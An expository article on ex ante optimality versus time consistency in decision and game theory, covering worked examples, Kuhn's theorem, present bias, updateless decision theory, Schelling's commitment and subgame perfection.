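# Ex ante optimality and time consistency in game theory and economics

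## Plans judged in advance and choices judged at the moment

In game theory and economics, a plan is *ex ante* optimal if no other plan offers a higher expected payoff when it is made. A plan is time consistent if its remaining steps are still the best choice when the time comes to take them. The two properties usually coincide for a careful person deciding alone, but they differ more easily when other people are involved. For example, a firm may benefit from threatening any new rival with a price war, yet lose money by fighting one after a rival has entered the market anyway. Game theorists and economists have studied such gaps since the 1940s, in settings from card games to central banking.

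### A decision tree with two signals

A fruit grower must decide one evening whether to pick her crop or leave it on the trees overnight. The crop is worth 5 to her if she picks it now. If she leaves it, it will be worth 10 after a mild night and nothing after a frost. Before deciding, she hears a forecast of either frost or no frost. Of every 100 such nights, 30 bring frost and 70 are mild. The forecasters predict frost before 24 of the 30 frosty nights and 16 of the 70 mild ones.

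Game theorists draw a problem like this as a tree. Chance moves first and determines the weather and the forecast, which gives four branches, and the grower then chooses at a point on each branch. She knows the forecast but not the coming weather, so after a warning she could be at either of two points. These two points form an information set, which is a set of points that the player moving there cannot tell apart. The two points after an all-clear form another.

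A strategy, or policy, is a complete plan that gives one action for every information set. The grower has two information sets and two actions at each, so she has four strategies. She cannot plan to pick only when frost is really coming, because her plan must give the same action throughout an information set. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) build this restriction into their definition of a strategy in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. Theorists use "strategy" to mean either the plan in a player's mind or a description of what she will actually do. Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito (2025) distinguish these two senses in *Sequential Games*, and they coincide for a player who always carries out her plans.

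Before hearing the forecast, the grower puts the probability of frost at 30 percent, which is her prior. After the forecast, she updates it by Bayes' rule. Out of 100 nights, 40 come with a warning and 24 of those bring frost, so a warning raises the probability to 60 percent. The other 60 nights come with an all-clear and 6 of those bring frost, so an all-clear lowers it to 10 percent. Osborne (2005), in *Strategic and extensive games*, gives this as the standard model of a player with partial information, who starts from a prior and acts on the posterior she forms after receiving her signal. The theory assumes that she ranks her options by expected utility, the average of each option's possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

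| Plan | Expected payoff after a warning | Expected payoff after an all-clear | Expected payoff before the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Always wait | 4 | 9 | 7.0 |
| Pick on a warning, otherwise wait | 5 | 9 | 7.4 |
| Wait on a warning, otherwise pick | 4 | 5 | 4.6 |

The last column holds the ex ante judgement, which the grower makes before any private information or chance event is revealed. The two middle columns hold the interim judgement, which she makes after hearing the forecast but before knowing the weather. (In games with several players, "interim" means that a player has learned her own information but not everyone else's.) An ex post judgement is made after the night is over. By that standard, even the best plan goes wrong on 22 nights in 100. On 16 of them she picks after a false alarm, and on the other 6 she trusts an all-clear and loses the crop.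 A grower who knew the weather in advance would average 8.5. The difference between 8.5 and 7.4 is no reason to think that she planned badly, because nobody can act on an ex post judgement.

The first and last columns together are the normal form of her problem, which lists the complete strategies with their payoffs. With a second player, this list becomes a table with one player's strategies down the side and the other's across the top, and "the best plan" is defined only relative to what the other player will do. The usual answer is Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only her own.

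### When the two judgements agree

Picking is better after a warning (5 against 4), and waiting is better after an all-clear (9 against 5). The plan that combines them also has the highest ex ante payoff. The same agreement holds for any single decision maker who has fixed preferences and perfect recall, updates by Bayes' rule, and faces chance but no other players. Her plan is ex ante optimal exactly when it is optimal at every information set that it reaches with positive probability. Perfect recall means that she never forgets what she once knew or did; the formal condition dates from 1953. Piccione and Rubinstein treated the result as well known, as did Battigalli (1997) in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*.

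To see why it holds, take the information sets at which the decision maker might make her first move. Write P(I) for the probability that she arrives at set I, and V(I, s) for her expected payoff from there on if she follows plan s, worked out with the beliefs she will hold at I. Her ex ante expected utility is then a weighted sum:

U(s) = Σ P(I) × V(I, s) + c

The constant c accounts for chance events that end the decision problem before she can act. Piccione and Rubinstein use this sum in the appendix to their paper. It relies on perfect recall, which guarantees that she can recognise her first move as such, so P(I) depends on chance alone. Perfect recall also means that she remembers which set she started from, so her plans for what follows I affect only V(I, s).

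Suppose a plan is ex ante optimal, but at some set I a different continuation would earn her d more. Switching to that continuation would raise U by P(I) × d, so if P(I) is positive, the original plan was not optimal, a contradiction. Conversely, if every term with a positive weight is as large as it can be, so is the sum. The probability of reaching a later set depends on her own earlier moves, but revising the plan from that set onward doesn't change those moves, so U still rises by the gain times that probability.

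For the grower, the sum is 0.4 × V(warning) + 0.6 × V(all-clear). The largest possible values are 5 and 9, which give 2 + 5.4 = 7.4, the figure in the table. A grower who waited after a warning would get 1 less on 40 nights in 100, so her average would fall by 0.4 to 7.0.

The grower would pay nothing for commitment, an arrangement made in advance that removes or penalises later departures from a plan, because she will want to follow her plan anyway. It also does not matter when she decides. In a sequel to their paper, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) asked whether a model should contain a planning stage or only decisions made at the time of acting, and they counted this among the questions whose answers make no difference under perfect recall.

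A plan can be optimal ex ante even if it prescribes a bad choice at a point it reaches with probability zero. In an example from *Rational Planning in Multistage Games* (Battigalli, 2026), Ann can stay out of a game and collect 2, or go in and choose between two actions at the same moment as Bob. She thinks Bob is equally likely to do either of two things, so inside the game her better action is worth 1.5 on average and her worse one 0.5. She should therefore stay out. But the plan "stay out, and take the worse action if I ever find myself inside" also earns 2, so it is just as good ex ante. Battigalli calls a strategy sequentially optimal if it is best at every point in the game, and weakly sequentially optimal if it is best at the points it does not itself rule out. Only the stricter property excludes this plan. The difference is harmless for a lone decision maker, but it matters a good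 deal when another player is trying to work out what Ann would do if she went in.

### Five assumptions that can fail

The argument assumes that preferences are stable, that others do not react to the plan, that the agent has perfect recall, that both judgements use the same prior, and that nobody rewards or punishes a choice based on a prediction of it. Economists and game theorists have studied failures of the first four assumptions at length. In most of these cases, one can identify where the weighted sum fails.

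The most familiar failure comes from changing tastes. Suppose the value of 5 for picking the fruit already accounts for the evening's work it takes. When the evening comes, the work seems more burdensome, and the grower now values picking at only 3. After a warning she therefore waits, which she values at 4. By the preferences she planned with, her average has dropped from 7.4 to 7.0, and she would have paid up to 0.4 in advance for someone to make her pick. V(I, s) has changed between the two dates, so the two judgements no longer concern the same sum. It isn't obvious which judgement is rational. Battigalli treats as basic a plan that a player builds backward from the last move, correctly foreseeing her own later behaviour, and he describes it as a kind of equilibrium within one person. In his account, such a plan is also the best available at every point only if preferences are dynamically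 consistent, as they are under expected utility.

Other people create no conflict between the plan a person judges best in advance and the choice she judges best at the moment, so long as they behave the same way whatever she plans. The difficulty starts when they form expectations about her plan and act on them. In a small game that Osborne uses, player 1 chooses X or Y, and player 2 sees the choice and replies. After X, player 2 can take 1 for herself and leave 2 for player 1, or leave both with nothing. After Y, she can take 2 and leave him 1, or again leave both with nothing. If he believes she would answer X by leaving both with nothing, he will choose Y and she will collect 2. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But if he chooses X anyway, carrying out her plan gives her 0 instead of 1, and Osborne argues that it would be unreasonable of player 1 to expect her to do it. Her plan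 for X affects the probability that he chooses X, and therefore the weights in her expected payoff, so she would benefit from being able to commit to the plan in advance.

With imperfect recall, the weights can change even when there is only one decision-maker. Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known case is a driver who cannot tell which of two motorway exits he has reached. How likely he is to be at the second exit depends on what he does at the first, and therefore on the rule he is evaluating. They point out that this violates an assumption of the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, that states of the world are independent of the act. The plan that was best when he set out may then look wrong on the road, although he has learned nothing he did not expect to learn and his preferences have not changed.

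The two judgements can also differ when people disagree about the prior. Suppose the grower leaves the decision to a manager who agrees with her about how reliable the forecasters are, but who thinks that only 15 nights in 100 bring frost. After a warning he puts the probability of frost at about 38 percent, expects about 6.2 from waiting, and waits. Under her prior this is a mistake that she would have paid to prevent, but under his her plan was never the best one. The same conflict can arise within one person if her later beliefs do not follow from her earlier ones by Bayes' rule. Osborne's definition of a game with private information allows each player a different prior, although he notes that in many applications all players share one. When priors differ, a claim that a plan is ex ante optimal must specify whose prior it uses.

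The last assumption is that the grower's payoff after one signal does not depend on a prediction of what she would do after the other. Suppose that before the season a very reliable predictor studies every grower, and that on each all-clear night it pays 1 to any grower who, by its prediction, would have waited if there had been a warning. Judged in advance, the best plan is now always to wait, which earns 7.0 from the fruit and 0.6 from the predictor, or 7.6, while the old plan still earns 7.4. But a grower who has just heard a warning will collect nothing from the predictor that night whatever she does, and picking is worth 5 to her while waiting is worth 4. Chance fixes the weights here, as the argument requires, but the argument fails because V(all-clear, s) now depends on what she would do after a warning, so she can no longer maximise the terms one at a time. Philosophers call a decision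 Newcomb-like when something outside the agent's causal control depends on a prediction of her choice, or otherwise correlates with it. The grower's problem has the same structure as counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which a predictor asks for money after one result of a coin toss and, after the other result, would have paid a larger sum only to someone who would have handed the money over.

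Updateless decision theory is a proposal for such cases. An agent who follows it chooses the policy that is best by her prior and keeps to it even after learning more, whereas a standard agent chooses the best action by her updated beliefs. According to the Alignment Forum's *Updateless Decision Theory*, Wei Dai originated the idea. An updateless grower would wait after the warning and average 7.6. Whether she would be right to wait is disputed.

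The older results show where the proposal makes a difference. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Updateless decision theories*, writes that the two ways of choosing give identical policies in normal problems but may differ in some Newcomb-like ones. The benchmark defines "normal" precisely, and the list of assumptions suggests that the exceptions include many problems without predictors. The Alignment Forum entry itself includes ordinary threats among them. An updateless agent may carry out a threat that harms her if, under her prior, being the kind of agent who does so rarely leaves her worse off. Economists knew of this problem long before anyone proposed updateless choice. They mostly treated the advantage of the ex ante plan as something a player has to secure by an actual commitment, such as a contract or a change in the law, and not as a reason to act against her own interest when the time comes.

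## 1953–1976: When a plan can be chosen one step at a time

Unlike the fruit grower, a poker player needs to be unpredictable, because an opponent who can work out when she bluffs will take her money. She could pick a complete plan at random before the game and follow it, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. Or she could make a separate random draw at each information set when she reaches it, which is a behavioural strategy.

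In 1953 the American mathematician Harold Kuhn proved that if a player has perfect recall, then for every mixed strategy she might use, some behavioural strategy gives every outcome of the game the same probability, whatever the other players do. Separate draws can therefore produce every pattern of play that the single draw can, even though a behavioural strategy can take far fewer probabilities to describe. A player with ten information sets and two actions at each has 1,024 complete plans, so describing a mixed strategy takes 1,023 probabilities, while describing a behavioural strategy takes only ten.

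Foo and Schipper (2026), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, count Kuhn's theorem among the most fundamental theorems about games that unfold move by move. They point out that nearly all of game theory and its applications assumes perfect recall. The theorem lets a theorist look for an equilibrium by asking what each player does at each information set, without listing complete plans. It also matters when no player randomizes. If player 2 is unsure which plan player 1 has adopted, her uncertainty has the same form as a mixed strategy. Hillas and Kvasov note in *Backward Induction in Games Without Perfect Recall* (2018) that, under perfect recall, behavioural strategies can express the same uncertainty.

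### Perfect recall and Kuhn's construction

In 1975, the German economist Reinhard Selten gave a formal definition of perfect recall that is equivalent to Kuhn's and, in Hillas and Kvasov's view, perhaps closer to the intuitive idea of never forgetting. The definition applies to any two points x and y in the same information set of a player. If she moved at an earlier point x′ on the way to x, then on the way to y she must have moved at some point y′ in the same information set as x′ and taken the same action there.

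Piccione and Rubinstein state the requirement in terms of the player's experience, which is the sequence of information sets she has visited and actions she has taken. Her experience must be the same at every point in an information set, though the points may differ in what chance or the other players have done.

To build the behavioural strategy, take an information set I and an action a that is available there. Some of the player's plans rule out I by their own earlier moves. Discard those, and give a the share of the remaining weight that belongs to plans taking a:

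b(a at I) = (weight of plans that allow I and take a there) / (weight of plans that allow I)

The lecture notes *Games in Extensive Form* contain the construction in this form. If every plan with positive weight rules out I, the player never reaches I, and any probabilities can be used there.

Suppose a player first chooses L or R. R ends her part in the game, and after L she chooses l or r. Her mixed strategy puts weight 1/2 on the plan (L, l), 1/4 on (L, r) and 1/4 on (R, l). All plans allow the first choice, and those that take L have a total weight of 3/4, so she plays L with probability 3/4. Only (L, l) and (L, r) allow the later choice. The plan that takes l has weight 1/2 out of their total of 3/4, so she plays l with probability 2/3. The outcomes then have the same probabilities as under the mixed strategy: 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 for L followed by l, 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 for L followed by r,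 and 1/4 for R. The plan (R, l) doesn't count towards the probability of l because a player who follows it never reaches the later choice. Adding up the weights of all plans that contain l would wrongly give 3/4.

The same example shows why so many fewer numbers are enough. Moving the last 1/4 from (R, l) to (R, r) would have no observable effect, because a player who chooses R never reaches the choice between l and r. Mixed strategies contain a great deal of detail about choices that the player's own earlier moves rule out.

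The general proof is a matter of cancelling fractions. Write W(I) for the weight of plans that allow I, and W(I, a) for the weight of those that also take a there. If a path through the game has the player taking a₁ at I₁, a₂ at I₂ and a₃ at I₃, her behavioural strategy contributes this factor to its probability:

W(I₁, a₁)/W(I₁) × W(I₂, a₂)/W(I₂) × W(I₃, a₃)/W(I₃)

With perfect recall, every route to I₂ passes through I₁, where she takes a₁. The plans that allow I₂ are therefore exactly those that prescribe a₁ at I₁, so W(I₂) equals W(I₁, a₁). Similarly, W(I₃) equals W(I₂, a₂). Each numerator cancels the next denominator, and W(I₁) is 1 because no earlier choice of hers could rule out I₁. This leaves W(I₃, a₃), the total weight of plans that follow this path wherever it is her turn. Her mixed strategy contributes the same amount, and chance and the other players multiply both contributions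 by the same factor.

Conversely, if some player lacks perfect recall, at least one mixed strategy has no behavioural equivalent. Sources differ on who proved this. Foo and Schipper attribute both directions to Kuhn and remark that most textbooks give only one. But Thompson (1952), in *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, credits Kuhn with showing that perfect recall is sufficient and presents the proof that it is necessary as his own.

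Converting separate draws into a single draw requires a much weaker condition than the reverse, namely that no path through the game crosses the same information set twice. Kuhn's definition of a game ruled out such paths, but the mathematician John Isbell allowed them in 1957. The famous example is a driver who cannot tell one motorway exit from the next.

Kuhn also assumed that a player can list all her plans. Foo and Schipper study players who are unaware of some possible actions until they discover them during play, and who can therefore randomize only over partial plans. Perfect recall still guarantees that any such randomization has an equivalent behavioural strategy, provided that a player never invents a false past to explain how she reached her current position. The converse fails unless each player's awareness stays constant along every path of play. Foo and Schipper concede that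 this is a strong condition.

### When a player forgets her own move

Suppose a player chooses left or right, forgets her choice, and then chooses left or right again. Before starting, she can toss one coin and decide to go left twice on heads and right twice on tails. *Games in Extensive Form* uses this case to show that separate random draws at each choice cannot always reproduce the results of a single draw made beforehand. With separate draws, she can avoid going left and then right only by never starting with left, which rules out going left twice, or by always finishing with left, which rules out going right twice.

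A person with no opponent loses nothing by this, since some fixed plan will serve her at least as well as tossing the coin. Against an opponent, the loss can be substantial. Hillas and Kvasov adapt an example from Kuhn in which two players compete for a fixed sum and a coin toss decides who moves. On heads, player 1 may stop and lose 1, or continue. On tails, player 2 may stop and lose 1, or continue. If that player continues, player 1 then chooses between S and D without remembering which of them made the earlier move. If he made it, he wins 2 with S and loses 2 with D. If player 2 made it, these payoffs are reversed.

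Player 1 has two sensible plans. He can continue on heads and choose S later, or stop on heads and choose D later. If he stops on heads, D is the better choice because he will face the later choice only after a move by player 2. His payoffs from the two plans, averaged over the coin toss, are as follows.

| Player 1's plan | If player 2 continues on tails | If player 2 stops on tails |
|---|---|---|
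| Continue on heads, then S | 0 | 1.5 |
| Stop on heads, then D | 0.5 | 0 |

His best mixed strategy is to continue and choose S with probability 1/4, and to stop and choose D with probability 3/4. This earns him 3/8 on average whatever she does. If he instead draws the two choices separately, continuing with probability p and choosing S with probability q, his average payoff is (1 − p)(1/2 − 2q) if she continues and p(2q − 1/2) if she stops. These can never both be positive, so she can always hold him to zero or less. Coordinating his two choices therefore raises the average payoff he can guarantee himself from 0 to 3/8.

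The game has no equilibrium in behavioural strategies. Whatever player 2 does, one of player 1's two sensible plans earns him at least 3/8, so in equilibrium he must get at least that much. But whichever behavioural strategy player 1 uses, player 2 has a reply that leaves him with nothing. Hillas and Kvasov trace the problem to the definition of equilibrium, which lets a player coordinate his choices when he departs from his strategy but not when he follows it. But Thompson showed that behavioural strategies are enough in some games without perfect recall, namely those equivalent, in a sense he made precise, to a game that has it.

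Piccione and Rubinstein describe a reading that Isbell proposed in 1957, in which the "player" is an organisation of many agents who have the same interests and act on different occasions. A person who forgets within moments whether he has just moved may seem odd, but an organisation may "forget" because its agents cannot communicate or because it has to keep their instructions simple. In 1952 Thompson had already suggested that a team might be treated as a player. He gave this as a reason to study behavioural strategies, since the members might be unable to agree on a common strategy between games or to talk during them.

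On this reading, player 1 is a pair of partners who share a payoff. One decides whether to stop or continue on heads, and the other chooses between S and D without knowing what has happened. If they can meet beforehand and make one secret draw, they can expect 3/8. If they cannot, they can guarantee themselves nothing. Each partner, knowing the result of the draw, wants to do his part, so they need no contract or penalty. Planning in advance helps here only because the draw gives each partner information he would otherwise lack when he acts.

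### Strotz's three planners

Kuhn's theorem shows which plans a player is able to carry out one step at a time, but it doesn't show whether she will want to. The economist Robert Strotz raised that question for a single person with a good memory in his 1955 paper *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He considered a consumer who plans her spending over a future period to maximise its utility as she judges it now. She may fail to follow the plan even if, as Lotito explains in the review *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, her means and future desires turn out exactly as she predicted, because she then judges them from a later date.

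Suppose the weight a person gives to a payoff depends only on how far off it is, and let D(k) be the weight of a payoff k days away. Judged today, a payoff on day t + 1 counts D(t + 1)/D(t) times as much as one on day t. When day t arrives, this ratio becomes D(1)/D(0). She will stick to every plan she might make only if the two ratios are equal for every t, so each extra day must reduce the weight by the same proportion. Then D(k) = δᵏ for some constant δ, which economists call exponential discounting. Strotz showed that if she discounts by distance in any other way, she will make plans that she later wants to revise.

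Present bias is the simplest departure. Suppose a woman gives full weight to today and a weight of 1/2 to every later day, a kind of discounting that Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced in 1968. She is considering a task that would take effort tomorrow, which she values at −6, and bring a benefit of 10 the day after. Today she values the task at ½(−6) + ½(10) = 2, so she plans to do it. Tomorrow the effort will be immediate, and she will value the task at −6 + ½(10) = −1, so she will not do it. If she gets the same offer every day, she will always plan to do the task the next day and never do it.

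Strotz distinguished three ways of dealing with such a conflict. A naive planner does not foresee it, so she adopts the plan that looks best today and later abandons it. A planner who precommits makes arrangements today that will force her to do tomorrow what she now thinks best. A consistent planner cannot precommit, but she correctly predicts her own behaviour and chooses the best plan among those she would follow.

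Adding a smaller task, with payoffs of −2 tomorrow and 5 the day after, illustrates all three. The task is worth ½(−2) + ½(5) = 1.5 to her today and −2 + ½(5) = 0.5 tomorrow, so she would actually do it. She must sign up for one task today, and she can drop it tomorrow but cannot switch.

| Planner | Signs up today for | Does tomorrow | Value as judged today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | the large task | nothing | 0 |
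| Precommitted | the large task, with a fine for dropping it | the large task | 2 |
| Consistent | the small task | the small task | 1.5 |

Any fine above 1 is enough, and she never pays it. If her alternative were to plan consistently, she would give up as much as 0.5 today to be able to set one. A naive planner would gain the most from a fine but sees no point in it.

Here the plan that is best ex ante is not time consistent. The naive planner chooses it and gets nothing from it. The consistent planner chooses the best of the time-consistent plans. Lotito describes her as avoiding dynamic inconsistency, which is true of her conduct, since she does what she planned. But her two judgements still conflict, and the conflict leaves her 0.5 worse off. Twenty years later, economists found a similar conflict in governments whose preferences do not change.

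### Later selves as players

A consistent planner treats her future choices as facts she can predict and influence but cannot decide, just as a player in a game treats an opponent's replies. Strotz wrote that "[t]he individual over time is an infinity of individuals", which Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, quotes as an early version of what economists now call the multiple-selves approach. Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari formalized this approach in 1973 by treating the planner at each decision date as a separate player and looking for a Nash equilibrium among these players. In the example, today's self chooses the task and tomorrow's self decides whether to do it. The large task is worth 2 to today's self and −1 to tomorrow's, so they disagree about it as two people might.

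A consistent planner can work backward from a fixed last date, as the woman with the two tasks did, but has nowhere to start if there is no last date. An equilibrium among the planner's selves needs no starting point because it is a rule that covers every date at once.

In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond moved the problem from consumption plans to decision trees, using an example that Lotito retells. A man is considering an addictive drug. He would most like to take it for a while and stop before it harms him, would next prefer never to take it, and would least like to become an addict. But once he has started, he will prefer continuing to stopping. If he is naive, he starts, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. If he is "sophisticated", Hammond's term for Strotz's consistent planner, he foresees that he would not stop, so he never starts. His tastes change because he takes the drug,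 whereas in Strotz's model tastes change merely because time passes. Hammond argued that the cause makes no difference and that the essential feature is the reversal of preferences.

Hammond also found that neither way of choosing resembles the pursuit of a stable goal. The sophisticated man abstains when all three outcomes are on the tree. If addiction is removed, he takes the drug and stops, even though he would not have chosen addiction anyway. The naive man becomes an addict when all three outcomes are available, but would abstain if stopping were impossible from the outset. No single ranking of the three outcomes explains either pattern. Under Hammond's assumptions, naive and sophisticated choice each correspond to a ranking only when the two coincide, in which case there was no conflict to begin with.

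Siniscalchi cites an objection by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer that the multiple-selves approach gives up economists' usual assumption that the individual is the one who acts. He adds that the approach offers little guidance on policy, because if today's self and tomorrow's self disagree about the fine, it isn't clear whose welfare a government should protect. He shows that one can describe a sophisticated person without splitting her into selves, by looking at how she ranks whole decision problems today. The woman with the two tasks would value the large task at 2 if she had to do it. If she may drop it, she values it at 0, the same as if she had to drop it. She would like to see herself do the task but places no value on having the option, which reveals that she does not expect to do it.

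### Plans without expected utility

People can also abandon a plan even when their tastes stay the same. Besides procrastinators, Shefrin (2025) mentions people who decide in advance which risks they will accept and then change their minds as events unfold. This can happen to anyone whose preferences violate expected utility, because the weighted sum that makes ex ante and interim judgements agree requires utility to be linear in probabilities.

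The standard example is a paradox from the French economist Maurice Allais, which Howard Raiffa recast in 1968 as a two-stage choice. With probability 0.89, the person receives a fixed prize and makes no choice. Otherwise, she chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. If the fixed prize is also $1 million, most people planning ahead prefer the certain million, which makes them rich whatever happens. If the fixed prize is nothing, most prefer the gamble. But someone who has reached the choice faces the same two options in both cases. If she considers only what lies ahead, she will make the same choice in both and break one of her plans.

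Theorists call considering only what lies ahead consequentialism. In work published from 1988, Hammond used it to defend expected utility: if a rational agent's choices depend only on the consequences still open to her, and she carries out her plans, the Allais pattern cannot occur. Mark Machina in 1989 and Edward McClennen in 1990 replied by rejecting consequentialism while still holding that a rational agent carries out her plans. Machina argued that a risk a person has already borne can reasonably affect what she prefers next. McClennen described a resolute chooser, who picks the plan that is best at the outset and follows it even when she would by then prefer something else. No contract or penalty holds her to the plan, which makes her the nearest thing in this literature to an updateless agent. Lotito applies the idea to Hammond's potential addict, who would take the drug and then stop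 because he had resolved to. It is hard to believe that a resolution would be enough to stop him, though it is much more plausible that one would be enough in the Allais case.

Grant, Roorda and Yang (2022), in *The 'Sure-Thing Principle' and the Optimality of Consistent Plans*, state such a rule precisely. To compare two actions after some event, the person asks which would have made the better complete plan in advance, holding fixed what she would have done had the event not occurred. She will then want to carry out any plan that was best ex ante, which they admit is nearly true by definition. But she may also want to carry out a plan that was not best. Suppose an investor will choose between a wind farm and a reactor after an election. She most prefers the plan of building the wind farm whoever wins, then the reactor whoever wins, and least prefers the two plans that depend on the result.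 If she has settled on the reactor, then after either result she will judge that switching would have made her plan worse, so she will stay with her second choice. Grant and colleagues prove that a consistent planner who follows this rule is sure to reach the best plan if and only if her preferences rule out such cases, meaning that if a change to her plan brings no improvement when made only after the event, and none when made only after its opposite, it also brings none when made after both.

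Similar conflicts arise when people dislike unknown odds. In Siniscalchi's example, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are amber and the rest are blue or green in unknown proportions. A cautious person judges each bet by the worst possible composition. She has two options, which both pay 1 if the ball drawn is green. If it is not green, the safe option pays 1/2. With the other option, she first learns that the ball is not green and then bets on amber or blue for a prize of 1. In advance, planning to bet on blue is worth 2/3, because exactly 60 balls are blue or green, while planning to bet on amber is worth only 1/3 in the worst case. Once she learns that the ball is not green, she switches to amber, because amber has a chance of at least 1/3 and there may be no blue balls. A consistent planner foresees this switch and takes the safe option, which is worth 1/2.

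In papers published in 2007 and 2009, Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff changed the updating instead. They characterised rules under which a person who dislikes unknown odds revises her beliefs so that her ex ante plan remains the best choice. For the urn, one such revision would discard every composition with fewer than 16 blue balls. Given that the ball is not green, the chance of blue is then at least 16/46, or about 35 percent, while the chance of amber could be as low as 33 percent, so she keeps to her bet on blue. Learning that the ball is not green gives her no independent reason to discard those compositions. Under rules of this kind, her beliefs after the draw can depend on which bets were on offer and which she had planned to make.

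## 1956–1975: Threats, commitment and subgame perfection

A person who expects to abandon her own plan can gain from a fine that stops her. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the American economist Thomas Schelling argued that people whose preferences never change can also gain from binding themselves, because doing so affects somebody else. He wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea in graduate school, while reading reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he saw it at work continually.

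In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this. The buyer says he will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him, since the buyer would still gain at any price below $20,000. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would then leave him $2,000 worse off than not buying. The seller can accept $16,000 or keep the house, and if he accepts, the buyer never pays the forfeit.

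The bet works only if the seller can see it, the buyer cannot get out of it, and the seller has not already bound himself to a higher price. To isolate the last condition, Schelling imagined a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. In that society, whoever makes a final offer first wins. But if the two sides bargain by letter, both may sign final offers before either letter arrives, and then there is no sale. A person known to be out of reach has an advantage, because no message from the other side can stop him from committing himself.

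Schelling also saw a weakness in the bet. The third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller can offer him a modest sum to release the buyer. Bets with many people would be safer, because negotiating with all of them would cost the seller more. Schelling wrote that outside the imaginary society there is no simple, universal way to commit, so who can commit, and how, is mainly an empirical question.

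### The value of moving first

Schelling described the first commitment as a kind of first move. Economists already had a model of the value of moving first. Heinrich von Stackelberg had argued that a firm competing with one rival gains if it can commit to a level of output. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, a 2024 conference paper, names him as perhaps the first theorist to study commitment.

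Suppose two firms sell the same product. The price is 14 minus their total output, and each unit costs 4 to make. If the firms produce q₁ and q₂, firm 1's profit is

q₁ × (10 − q₁ − q₂)

For any given q₂, this is largest when q₁ = (10 − q₂)/2, and swapping the labels gives firm 2's best reply. If the firms choose at the same time, each must be giving its best reply to the other, which happens only when both produce 10/3. This is the solution of the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot. Gul notes in an article on the 1994 Nobel Prize that Cournot computed what economists would now call the Nash equilibrium.

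If firm 1 commits to its output first, it can expect firm 2 to produce (10 − q₁)/2. Firm 1's profit is then q₁(10 − q₁)/2, which is largest at q₁ = 5.

| | Output of firm 1 | Output of firm 2 | Price | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 3.33 | 3.33 | 7.33 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Firm 1 commits first | 5 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 12.5 | 6.25 |

The 12.5 is firm 1's Stackelberg payoff, the most a player can earn by committing to a strategy first and letting the others respond. Firm 1 gains 1.4 from the commitment and firm 2 loses nearly 4.9.

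Firm 1's output of 5 is not time consistent. Once firm 2 has settled on 2.5, firm 1 would rather cut back to 3.75 and earn about 14.1. If firm 2 expects firm 1 to remain free to do this, it will not settle on 2.5, and the two are back at 10/3 each. Firm 1 therefore needs something that makes its output hard to change, such as having already made the goods. (Handing the decision to a manager with different incentives can serve the same purpose.)

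A commitment can also be conditional, which Schelling distinguished from merely moving first. Suppose firm 1 will choose its output after seeing firm 2's, but can commit in advance to producing 5 if firm 2 produces nothing and 10 otherwise. Any output by firm 2 would then push the price below cost, so firm 2 produces nothing and firm 1 earns 25, twice what it could get by committing to a fixed output.

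But carrying out this threat would lose firm 1 money. Schelling observed that someone who makes such a threat has no incentive to carry it out, either before the event or after, but does have an incentive to bind himself to it, because he will not have to carry out a threat that succeeds.

Promises raise the same problem. A kidnapper may want to release his prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him, but neither can make the promise binding. Schelling used this case to show that the ability to commit can benefit both sides. He similarly explained that textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges because a corporation without it could not convincingly promise to repay a loan.

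### A Nash equilibrium with an incredible threat

The simplest case of a threat without such backing involves an incumbent firm and a possible entrant. If the entrant stays out, the incumbent earns 5 and the entrant earns 1 elsewhere. If it enters, the incumbent can share the market, in which case each firm earns 2, or fight a price war, in which case each earns 0. The normal form below lists the incumbent's payoff first.

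| | Incumbent plans to share | Incumbent plans to fight |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 5, 1 | 5, 1 |
| Entrant enters | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

In one Nash equilibrium, the entrant enters and the incumbent shares. In another, the incumbent plans to fight and the entrant stays out. The entrant would get 0 instead of 1 by entering, and the incumbent would gain nothing by changing its plan to fight, because it never has to act on that plan.

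Like the threat in Osborne's game to leave both players with nothing, the incumbent's threat to fight is hard to believe, because after entry the incumbent would earn 2 by sharing and 0 by fighting. Nash equilibrium does not rule out such threats because it requires each player's plan to be optimal only against what the other player is actually going to do.

Selten proposed a stricter requirement in 1965, in a paper on competition among a few firms. Selten (1974) later explained in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* that he wanted to exclude equilibria that prescribe disequilibrium behaviour in parts of the game that play does not reach. He first called the requirement "perfectness" and renamed it subgame perfection in the later paper. A subgame is a part of the game that could be played as a game by itself. It starts at a point where the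 player moving knows exactly where she is, contains everything that can follow, and does not cut through any information set. Strategies are subgame perfect if they form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that are not reached when the players follow these strategies.

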